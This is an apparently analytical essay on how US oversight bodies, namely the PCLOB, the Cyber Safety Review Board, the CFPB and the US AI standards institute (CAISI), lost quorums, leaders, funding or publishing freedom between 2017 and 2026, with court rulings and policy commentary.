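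The rebuilt board fell below its quorum again from early 2017 to October 2018, and for several months in 2021 and 2022. By January 2025 it had spent about seven of its seventeen years unable to vote. Resignations, expired terms and slow nominations caused those gaps, and none involved a dismissal.

### How to break a quorum

An appointing authority can stop a board by removing enough members to deny it a quorum. If *n* members are in office and the quorum is *q*, this takes *n* − *q* + 1 removals. A full five-member board with a quorum of three loses its quorum after three removals. Each existing vacancy, and each member who is about to leave anyway, reduces the number of removals needed by one.

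In January 2025 the PCLOB had four members: three Democrats (Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc) and one Republican, Beth Williams. On 21 January, the day after President Trump's inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed the Democrats and told them to resign within two days or lose their posts. None resigned, and the President dismissed all three. Franklin was about to leave anyway, so dismissing either of the other two would have broken the quorum.

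The administration alleged no misconduct and gave no other public reason specific to the three. In court it argued that it did not need one. LeBlanc and Felten, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, sued in February. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, their complaint alleged that the "sole purpose" of the removals was to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public uninformed. The removals did deny the board a quorum, but it is harder to establish that this was their purpose. The President was also dismissing Democrats from the Federal Trade Commission and other boards that kept or soon regained a quorum, which fits a general policy of removing the other party's appointees. The White House may not have cared that in this case the policy also stopped the board.

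The Record reported that Williams, now alone, could not open new projects or close existing ones, but that the staff could continue work the board had already approved. In May 2025, for example, the PCLOB released a staff report on facial recognition at airports, a subject it had been studying for years. It had used the same arrangement during its earlier gaps. A board in this position cannot respond to anything new. A staff report also lacks the authority of a vote by members from both parties. Without a quorum, the board could not have issued its 2014 findings on phone records.

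The President used the method again after *Slaughter*. In July 2026, a few months before the midterm elections, he emptied the leadership of the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting machines. In *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that career staff could continue daily operations but that decisions on voting technology and standards were at risk. Staff can do a lot under old instructions for a while, but this gets harder as the instructions go out of date, which happens faster in a technical field.

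### Why the missing removal clause mattered

Judge Reggie Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten in May 2025. He held that Congress had implicitly protected members from dismissal when it made the board independent, gave them fixed terms and deleted the words saying they served at the President's pleasure. He reasoned that the board could hardly check the executive, as it was set up to do, if the executive could dismiss its members for their findings. His order restored both men to office, and with Williams they made a quorum of three.

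The quorum lasted about six weeks, until three appeals court judges suspended Walton's order on 1 July while the government appealed. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) sets out their reasoning. The members report only to the President, so they are principal officers, whom he can normally remove at will. Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to change that, and the PCLOB's statute contains none. Courts have occasionally inferred a protection that Congress did not write, but only for bodies that decide cases, such as the War Claims Commission of the 1950s. The PCLOB instead analyses what the executive branch does and gives advice.

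Walton treated the deletion of the sentence in the 2007 rewrite as a sign that Congress wanted to end at-will removal. The Justice Department told the appeals court that Congress was unlikely to have created a removal restriction this way while rewriting so much of the statute, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Walton's reading better explains why Congress deleted the sentence, but the government's argument is stronger as a matter of drafting, because for-cause clauses were common in 2007 and Congress knew how to write one.

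*Slaughter* left some room for Congress to protect officials who only investigate and inform, because they use little or no executive power. But if a statute doesn't mention removal protection, this limited role counts against them, because under the appeals court's rule courts infer protection only for tribunals. An advisory board therefore needs an explicit protection clause more than a tribunal does. The PCLOB's members may lose without any court deciding whether such a clause would have been constitutional.

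LeBlanc and Felten also argued that the board could not do what its statute required without them. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had heard a similar argument about the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, and had still let the President keep the dismissed members out. They found that making a president work with officials he had removed would do greater harm. The interim ruling did not finally decide whether the dismissals were lawful, but it left the board without a quorum while the case continued.

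In the PCLOB case, the full appeals court declined to reconsider the order in July 2025. In October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The day after that decision, the justices refused to hear the appeal of the dismissed Merit Systems Protection Board member, Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reported. The PCLOB case was still before the appeals court in November 2026, when a Brennan Center for Justice commentary, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026), urged the judges to rule for the dismissed members. Days later a panel of the same court considered removals at two little-known boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*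 (Birle, 2026). The PCLOB was probably one of them.

A victory would now come too late for Felten, because his term expired on 29 January 2025 and the statute let him stay for at most one more year. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, but his return would add only one member to a board that had been reduced to one and needs three. Whoever wins, the board will depend on the President to nominate members and the Senate to confirm them.

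### Latombe v Commission

The dismissals also affected an agreement on transfers of personal data from the EU to the United States. European companies may send personal data freely to a country outside the EU only if the European Commission finds that the country protects it adequately. The EU's top court had annulled two such findings for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. The Commission adopted a third, known as the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It relied on new American safeguards, including the Data Protection Review Court, an executive-branch body set up to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance.

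Under the arrangement, the Attorney General consults the PCLOB before appointing the review court's judges. The White House also asked the board to examine the intelligence agencies' new privacy procedures and to review each year how they handle complaints. Without a quorum, the board can hardly do any of this with authority.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the finding, arguing among other things that the review court was not independent. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to eucrim, a European law journal, the General Court accepted that the Attorney General's duty to consult the PCLOB helped guarantee the judges' independence, although the board is formally part of the executive. Eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* also describes the board as only one of several layers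 of oversight, along with inspectors general and committees of Congress.

By then the PCLOB had one active member, but this made no difference because the General Court judged the finding on the facts of July 2023, when the board still had a quorum. EU Law Analysis (2025), an academic blog, objects that the Court of Justice had previously looked at the situation at the time of the case. It adds that the Commission can still suspend or repeal the finding if American protection weakens.

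The choice of date probably decided how much the dismissals could matter. It is defensible, since courts usually ask whether a decision was right when the authority made it. But it leaves the Commission to respond to later events, and the Commission negotiated the framework and has strong economic reasons to keep it. The ruling also contrasts with the Hungarian case, in which the Court of Justice held that the mere threat of early dismissal was enough to breach the duty of independence that binds EU member states. The test for a foreign country is looser because its protection only has to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, not identical.

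Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). If the court decides that later facts are relevant, it will have to consider how much the framework depended on a board that cannot vote.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less legal protection than the PCLOB, because no statute created it. President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set it up in 2021, and it began work the next year. The board was modeled on air crash investigators, with officials and private experts studying major computer security failures and publishing what had gone wrong. It could not fine anyone or compel a company to give evidence.

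The Cyber Safety Review Board completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a Chinese intrusion into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. The third, published in April 2024, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report. The board was purely advisory, and it obtained this public admission through the quality of its work and the attention it attracted.

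Late in 2024 the board began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, Cybersecurity Dive reported. On 20 January 2025, Inauguration Day, the acting secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed everyone on the department's advisory committees. In a memo quoted in Nextgov's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), he gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources" and ensuring that the department's activities put national security first. Outgoing members were welcome to reapply.

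The memo did not name the board, as TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* points out. It covered every committee in the department, which then included an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board founded in 2024. This makes it unlikely that Huffman was mainly trying to stop the telecoms inquiry. The stated reason still fits this board poorly, because an inquiry into Chinese access to American phone networks was plainly about national security and a part-time panel costs little. There were better arguments for changing the board. Some members worked for technology and security companies that competed with those under review, and critics had asked Congress for full-time investigators without such conflicts.

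Board members had no fixed terms to enforce or statute to cite in court, and few protested publicly. The dismissals mainly harmed the inquiry. One dismissed member told Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) that the board had needed a few years to settle how to run an investigation, and that this one was at an early stage. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any successors to start from scratch, with only the notes from earlier interviews. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency could continue their own work on the intrusions, but neither had the board's task of publishing an account of what the companies and the government had done wrong.

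## Acting heads at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The SEC took about six months to name a new audit board after its chair left. An agency with one director can get a new head overnight, because an acting director needs no Senate vote and has no fellow members to persuade. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed heads this way in 2017 and again in 2025, and both times President Trump's budget director ended up in charge. Acting directors have run the bureau for about 40% of the time since its first director, Richard Cordray, left in November 2017.

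### The protections of 2010

Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act, after the 2008 financial crisis, to write and enforce rules on mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and other consumer finance. Its designers expected the financial industry and its allies in Congress to try to weaken it over time, so they gave it a single director, who could act without bargaining with colleagues or needing a quorum. The director's five-year term was longer than a president's, and the president could end it early only for cause. The bureau got its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress's annual budget, which legislators often use to pressure agencies. The Fed had to transfer whatever the director judged reasonably necessary, up to 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

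Under the succession rule, the director, rather than the President, appoints a deputy, who "shall" serve as acting director in the director's "absence or unavailability".

These rules protect a director from outsiders but do little to stop one who wants the bureau to do less, because the director controls its funding requests, its staff and the choice of deputy.

### English v. Trump

Cordray resigned on 24 November 2017, before his term ended. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the day's events in *English v. Trump*. At noon Cordray made his chief of staff, Leandra English, deputy director, a post that had apparently been empty since August 2015. He announced that afternoon that she would take over when he left. At about 8:50 that evening, the White House announced that Mick Mulvaney, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, would be acting director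 instead. As a congressman, Mulvaney had co-sponsored a bill to abolish the bureau.

English sued on Sunday. By then, the bureau's general counsel had concluded that the President's choice of acting director was lawful, and the heads of its six divisions had agreed to treat Mulvaney as their boss. He moved into the director's office on Monday. English kept emailing staff as acting director, and Mulvaney told her by email to stop.

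Mulvaney qualified under the Vacancies Act because the Senate had already confirmed him as budget director. English relied on the deputy clause in Dodd-Frank. In her *Corrected Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2017), she argued that the word "shall" made her succession mandatory and that Dodd-Frank should prevail because it was the later and more specific law.

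Judge Timothy Kelly refused in January 2018 to remove Mulvaney. He relied mainly on the wording of the Vacancies Act, which is the only way to name an acting official unless another statute expressly provides another. Kelly read this to mean that the President can still use the Act when such a statute exists. Dodd-Frank also applies general federal laws about officers to the bureau except where a law expressly provides otherwise, and it doesn't mention the President's power to name an acting director. Under this reading, the deputy takes over by default, but the President may choose someone else.

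Kelly thought "shall" was a weak basis for English's claim. Dodd-Frank also provides that the director "shall" serve five years, yet nobody doubts that a director may resign. He also suspected that "absence or unavailability" might cover only temporary gaps, such as illness or a long flight, but he did not need to decide that question.

English also argued that the Act's exclusion of board members covered the bureau's director, who automatically sits on the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Kelly replied that the exclusion covers only people whom the President appoints directly to a board. If Congress had made the bureau a commission, the exclusion would have covered its members, and the President could not have used the Act to install Mulvaney.

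I think Kelly's reading is better, though it defeats the apparent purpose of letting the director pick the deputy. In 2017 the President could not dismiss the director over policy, but he could choose a temporary successor as soon as the director left. English resigned in July 2018 and dropped her appeal, so no higher court settled the question.

### What Mulvaney changed

Mulvaney made several changes that required no vote or public comment period. He began by freezing hiring, new rules and payments from the fund that compensates victims. In January 2018 he asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the coming quarter and had the bureau spend the $177 million reserve that Cordray had built up. That month the bureau dropped a lawsuit against four online payday lenders. Mulvaney took enforcement powers away from the office that dealt with lending discrimination, and in June he dismissed all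 25 members of the bureau's Consumer Advisory Board.

Final rules were harder to reverse. In October 2017 Cordray had issued a rule requiring payday lenders to check that borrowers could afford to repay. Mulvaney announced that the bureau would reconsider it, but the bureau did not revoke the requirement until July 2020, under his successor, Kathleen Kraninger. It kept the rule's limits on lenders' attempts to take money from borrowers' bank accounts.

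### Enforcement from Cordray to Chopra

The best-known comparison of the early directors is a 2019 study for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, by Christopher Peterson, a law professor who had worked at the bureau. Peterson found that publicly announced cases fell from a peak of 55 in 2015 to 11 in 2018, when Mulvaney was in charge until December. Relief for consumers in those cases averaged $43 million a week under Cordray, $6.4 million under Mulvaney and less than $1 million in Kraninger's first three months.

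Comparing 2018 with the peak year makes the fall in cases look as large as possible. The weekly average leaves out fines, including $1 billion that Mulvaney's bureau and another regulator imposed on Wells Fargo in April 2018. Nearly all of Mulvaney's total came from one settlement, in which Citibank agreed to repay $335 million. The drop in cases is still good evidence that a change of head changed what the bureau did. Investigations take years, so Mulvaney inherited many of them, and the bureau could hardly have run short of cases to bring within months.

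Kraninger, who had worked for Mulvaney at the budget office, won confirmation in December 2018 by 50 votes to 49. By the bureau's count, public enforcement actions recovered to 48 in 2020, the second-highest total in its history. Many were small, such as those against nine mortgage companies over misleading mailings to veterans.

President Biden asked Kraninger to resign on his first day in office. He could have fired her at will because *Seila Law* had ended the director's removal protection seven months earlier. His acting director, Dave Uejio, soon withdrew several of her policies, so Democrats too have used this design to change policy quickly. The Senate confirmed Rohit Chopra that September by 50 votes to 48, as Roll Call's *Senate confirms Chopra to head Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2021) reported.

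Chopra brought fewer cases than Kraninger had in 2020, but some were far larger. In December 2022 Wells Fargo agreed to pay its customers more than $2 billion and a fine of $1.7 billion. In 2023 the bureau counted 29 new actions and orders for about $3.07 billion in compensation. Most of that was a $2.7 billion judgment against credit repair companies that had gone bankrupt, so the amount ordered is a poor measure of what they could pay.

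The bureau has returned more than $21 billion to consumers, according to Warren (2026), *Warren Statement on Trump Nomination of Brian Johnson to be CFPB Director*. Elizabeth Warren, now a senator, first proposed the bureau. Cordray put the total at almost $12 billion when he left, so a little over half dates from his tenure.

### The stop-work orders of 2025

Trump fired Chopra on 1 February 2025, three years and four months into a five-year term. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ran the bureau for a few days and told staff to halt most of their work. Russell Vought, who, like Mulvaney, was director of the Office of Management and Budget, replaced Bessent on 7 February. By the next evening Vought had ordered staff to stop examining companies and opening investigations, and had told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. On 10 February he told employees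 not to do any work without permission.

The administration was open about wanting to get rid of the bureau. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025) begins with Elon Musk's post "CFPB RIP" and President Trump's remark that the bureau was "a very important thing to get rid of".

The bureau also began dropping lawsuits. Chopra's staff had sued the bank Capital One in January, accusing it of depriving savers of more than $2 billion in interest, and Vought's staff dropped the case in February. In April the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, told staff to cut examinations by half. By June 2026 the bureau had "largely been inoperable" since Trump's return, according to AP's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* (2026), and much of its recent activity had gone into undoing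 earlier work.

### The attempted layoffs

The employees' union sued within days of Vought's arrival. In March 2025 Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction that barred mass layoffs and required the bureau to continue its statutory work. When an appeals court loosened the order in April, the bureau sent dismissal notices to nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees within a week. Jackson blocked the dismissals the next day, and the appeals court soon restored the ban on mass layoffs.

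In August 2025, a three-judge appeals panel ruled two to one against the union. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the union's claims failed as a matter of law and that Jackson had lacked jurisdiction, according to JURIST's *US appeals court allows Trump administration to continue layoffs*. Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, saying that the President had tried to shut the bureau "without any statutory authorization whatsoever". She thought the bureau would have been gone by the end of March without the first court orders. The full appeals court set the panel's decision aside in December, before it led to any layoffs.

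The Justice Department proposed smaller cuts in March 2026. Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026) put them at about two-thirds of the workforce, while Bloomberg Law's *Trump Taps Capital One's Brian Johnson to Lead Hobbled CFPB* (2026) put them at about half of the staff who remained after hundreds of departures. The two figures may be shares of different totals. On 19 June the appeals court returned the case to Jackson but refused to let the cuts begin. In July she approved an agreement between the bureau and the union to pause layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to Berry's *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* (2026).

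The injunction could not prevent resignations. In May 2026 the bureau announced that it would reassign all staff to its Washington headquarters, which Reuters thought likely to cause employees to resign. Each such resignation reduces the staff as much as a dismissal does, but gives the union much less to challenge.

### The funding dispute

Funding the bureau through the Federal Reserve was supposed to keep politicians from cutting off its money. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2 in 2024. But the statute lets the director decide how much to request, so a head could request no money, as Mulvaney had already done.

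In November 2025 the administration went further and argued that the bureau could not lawfully take money from the Federal Reserve. Dodd-Frank has the Fed pay the bureau from the Fed's "combined earnings". The Justice Department read "earnings" as profits, and the Fed had been losing money since 2022. On this reading the bureau would have run out of cash in early 2026, although Congress had not voted to close it.

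Jackson rejected the theory on 30 December, and Vought requested $145 million in January. In September 2026 an Oregon judge held that the bureau's head cannot refuse to replenish its funding, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*. By the end of that month, three judges had rejected the attempt to halt the funding, according to *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026). The courts could not undo Congress's July 2025 cut to the cap on the bureau's funding, from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 expenses.

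### How a 210-day limit lasted eighteen months

The Vacancies Act would have limited Vought's service to 210 days, but nominations extend the time. Trump's first nominee, Jonathan McKernan, withdrew on 12 May 2025, which started a new 210-day period. In November, with a few weeks left, Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, an official at Vought's budget office. Levenbach was widely seen as a placeholder, according to American Banker's *With CFPB nominee lapse, Vought continues as acting director*. The Senate took no action and returned the nomination on 3 January 2026, which gave Vought until 1 August. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate sends Levenbach nomination to be CFPB director back to president* (2026) explains that the Act allowed no further extension.

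A president can therefore keep an acting head in place for well over a year by nominating people the Senate does not confirm. The Act was meant to protect the Senate's role in appointments, but the Senate's inaction in January allowed Vought to serve for another seven months.

There is also some doubt about whether the Act applied. It covers an official who "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether a dismissal counts. No court removed Vought on that ground.

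Paoletta became deputy director in June 2026 and acting director on 1 August, according to CFPB's *Mark Paoletta, Acting Director*. He was also general counsel at Vought's budget office. Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Reshuffles Senior Officials in Prelude to Vought's Exit* attributes his authority to the Vacancies Act. That is doubtful because the Act's time limit runs from the vacancy and does not restart with each new acting director. The deputy clause that failed to put English in charge has no time limit and is probably the firmer basis. Relying on it would let one acting director choose the next, although the clause was meant to let an independent director choose a successor. Paoletta's position is not entirely secure, since Judge Kelly doubted that the clause covers a permanent vacancy.

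Vought was expected to stay at the bureau as a senior adviser and remain in control in practice until the Senate confirmed a director, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Russell Vought expected to remain at CFPB as senior adviser* (2026).

In June 2026, Trump nominated Brian Johnson, Kraninger's former deputy and now an executive at Capital One, as director. Johnson told senators that he did not intend to eliminate the bureau, which he called "a creature of statute", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB director nominee Brian Johnson won't endorse eliminating the CFPB* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee voted in his favour along party lines on 17 September, according to Williams's *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking* (2026). The full Senate had not confirmed him by early December, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged it to do so in *Support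 for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026).

### How long each protection held

| Protection | How long it held | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | From 2011 to June 2020 | *Seila Law* |
| Five-year term | No director has completed one | Cordray resigned, Kraninger left at Biden's request, Trump fired Chopra |
| Succession by the director's deputy | Failed at its first test, in 2017 | The President's choice under the Vacancies Act |
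| Money from the Federal Reserve | Still in force | Acting directors declined to request it; Congress lowered the cap in 2025 |
| 210-day limit on acting heads | Delayed Vought's exit to 18 months | One withdrawn nomination and one that lapsed |
| Duties that the statute imposes on the bureau | Still enforceable in late 2026 | Departing staff and dropped cases |

Removal protection kept Cordray in office for ten months under a president who opposed his policies, long enough to finish the payday rule. After that protection ended, the most useful safeguard was Dodd-Frank's requirement that the bureau perform particular tasks, such as handling consumers' complaints, although this is not usually seen as a guarantee of independence. An agency with almost no employees cannot perform those tasks, which gave Jackson a legal reason to stop the layoffs. But the requirement protects only the tasks the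 law requires, and no judge ordered the bureau to bring as many cases as it had under Chopra.

### Was the bureau too insulated?

Critics have argued since 2010 that the bureau answers to nobody. Cordray could write rules for a large part of the economy without the agreement of any colleague, and Congress could not cut the bureau's budget without changing the law. A new president might have to wait years to replace the director. In 2011 Senate Republicans said they would not confirm anyone until Congress turned the bureau into a commission and took control of its funding.

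Mulvaney made the same case while running the bureau. In 2018 he asked Congress to fund it through the ordinary budget, require congressional approval of major rules and make the director answer to the President. He told a House committee that the law required him to appear but that he could "twiddle" his thumbs while members asked questions. Vought told both houses in July 2026 that he had found the agency "weaponized", according to Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026).

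The complaint was fair when Cordray ran the bureau, which had fewer ties to elected officials than almost any other American regulator. It is a poor defence of what happened in 2025, because by then the President could dismiss the director at will, and voters who wanted a gentler bureau could get one through a new director who brought fewer cases. Closing the bureau is a decision for Congress, which created it and can abolish it. In July 2025 Congress cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half but left its duties in place, which suggests that it wanted a smaller agency rather than none.

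### Speed and continuity

Having a single director allowed the bureau to be set up quickly. In January 2013, Cordray issued a large set of mortgage rules just before a Dodd-Frank deadline, when a commission might have split along party lines. Even in its worst months, the bureau had someone who could legally sign an order or settle a case, unlike a board without a quorum.

Each change of president can now reverse the bureau's enforcement within days. A commission whose members the President can fire at will is only slightly safer, because the President has to find several replacements and the Senate has to confirm them. Remaining members can also dissent in public and may know what the staff are working on. At the bureau, a lender that expects a friendlier director can delay a settlement until after the next election, which would have saved Capital One money.

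An acting head can also reverse policy much faster than a later director can rebuild the agency. Vought stopped examinations with one email, but a director who wanted to resume them at the old pace would first have to hire and train examiners, under a funding cap that Congress has cut by about half.

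## The US AI institute

Congress funds the US AI institute but has never written its duties into law. The judge who stopped the layoffs at the consumer bureau could point to tasks that Congress had told the bureau to perform, but nobody could make that argument for the institute. Officials at the Commerce Department and the White House can change its leader, name, mission and publications without a vote or a public comment period, and they changed all four between February 2025 and November 2026.

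### A unit of the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department created the institute within NIST, the standards agency, in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, just after he signed an executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order when he returned to office, but Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, noted that the revocation did not undo the institute. The institute was an office of the department, which could keep, rename or close it.

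The institute is funded from NIST's budget. For the 2026 budget year, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, and allocated $10 million of that to the institute, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). In the letter, members of Congress asked for full funding the next year. The $10 million allocation is the closest thing the institute has to a basis in law. It shows that Congress wants the institute to exist, but it does not establish who should run it or what it should publish.

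Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts the institute's funding for the year at about $15 million. That total includes the regular budget, which is still $10 million, and part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology.

The institute's testing depends on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the department announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones to fit the administration's AI policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under the agreements, government scientists can test models before and after release and do related research with the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that by the May announcement the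 institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

According to Transformer, neither companies nor federal agencies have a legal obligation to listen to the institute, so they can ignore results they dislike.

### The losses and the new mission of 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's founding head, announced her departure in early February 2025, after a year in the post and about two weeks after Trump took office. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) credits her with the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and with building ties to similar institutes abroad. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, so Kelly's departure left both the institute and its parent agency without a permanent head.

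The administration planned to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, according to reports on 19 February. It was targeting people on probation, which in the US civil service usually means the first year in a job. Most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was barely a year old. A cut aimed at recent hires across an agency therefore falls hardest on its newest unit, even if nobody singles that unit out.

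Meyer wrote at the time that the institute seemed "effectively done for", but it was publishing new evaluations by September. It is unclear how many specialists it lost that year. In July 2026 it had less than a third as many staff as its British counterpart, but Paul Christiano, a prominent former OpenAI researcher, was still its head of AI safety.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from the institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute had never been able to limit companies, because its guidance was voluntary.

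The institute's new mission mattered more than its new name. NIST (2025) told its outside advisers that the institute would stay within the agency and become industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research. Lutnick also directed it to assess foreign AI systems, including whether they might contain hidden backdoors, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome. The latter is an odd task for an institute that mainly produces measurements, because a scientist who finds a serious flaw in an American model gives foreign regulators a reason to act.

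Kelly's exit probably did not cause this change. At his confirmation hearing, before she announced she was leaving, Lutnick praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted a light-touch approach based on voluntary standards. He would have had the same authority over the institute if she had stayed.

The administration's AI Action Plan assigned the institute further tasks, though IFP, a Washington think tank, argued that recognising the need for the institute was not enough to equip it to carry them out. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing that the institute could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). That March, the institute's chief of staff gave NIST's advisers a list of five focus areas. Two concerned getting people at home and abroad to adopt American AI, and the others were competition with China, the secure use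 of AI, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST, 2026).

### Burns, Fall and Raman

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. His appointment ended within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job, who ended the appointment and why.

Sources told Mitchell, a reporter for the conservative Daily Signal, that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected someone else. A Commerce official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also reported that the White House intervened four days into his tenure, partly because of antipathy towards Anthropic. The Associated Press wrote that the department's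 new director "was hired and then fired within days".

The dispute over whether Burns had started may be about paperwork, since someone can spend four days in an office before his hiring paperwork is complete. The more important question is why Commerce changed its mind about a person it had just picked, and its version does not explain this. The Anthropic explanation does, because the company had recently refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply chain risk. But that explanation comes from press reports of private decisions, and the White House has not confirmed it. If it is right, Commerce probably chose Burns without first getting the White House to agree.

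Burns would not have had much of a legal case under any of the versions, because no statute protected the post and a new federal employee has few rights of appeal. The post may now be harder to fill. Most people who know how to test the strongest models have worked for one of the few companies that build them, so an administration that rejects candidates over a past employer has fewer to choose from.

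The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit, MeriTalk reported. He resigned as director in July 2026 after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but an official told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In April, the department had announced him as "the next Director", without calling him interim or acting, though he could still have agreed privately to a short stay.

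Arvind Raman then became acting director. He had been dean of engineering at Purdue University and had taken over as director of NIST only on 30 June. The department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press found Raman still doing both jobs.

The institute's director does not need Senate confirmation, so the Vacancies Act, which eventually forced Russell Vought out of the acting post at the consumer bureau, sets no time limit on an acting director. Raman can remain acting director for as long as the department chooses, while also running NIST.

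### What the institute stopped publishing

The most disputed change came during Fall's short tenure. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. The order requires the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026).

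A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which retells the Journal's report, adds that the institute was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

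The Associated Press's statement in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, because NIST's list of news items for the institute includes several that must date from after the reported pause.

| Kind of work | Before June 2026 | After the reported pause |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese models | DeepSeek models (September 2025); DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 |
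| Guidance for people who test or run models | Papers on the statistics of evaluations and on monitoring models after release | Draft practices for evaluating "uplift"; key practices for responding to incidents during training and testing |
| Work with the UK AI institute | A joint test of a model before its release (2024) | A further joint project |

The institute kept assessing Chinese models in public. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story, and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The institute also kept writing guidance. It is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft about uplift, the extra help a model gives to someone attempting something dangerous, such as making a pathogen.

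The pause therefore probably applied to results for American companies' models, which the institute tests under its agreements. Later in the same story, the Associated Press describes the halt more narrowly, as an end to public reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing, which fits NIST's list much better. The public lost less than the headlines implied, because the institute had rarely published such results. By May it had carried out more than 40 evaluations, but only a handful of model assessments appear on NIST's list.

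The security rationale is somewhat persuasive for a model that is not yet public. A hostile government would learn from a detailed report on the model's capabilities whether it was worth stealing, and criminals might learn what to try on release day. The rationale is less persuasive for a Chinese model with publicly downloadable weights (the numbers that make it work), because outsiders can test that model themselves. Security concerns alone could therefore explain why the institute seems to treat the two kinds of model differently.

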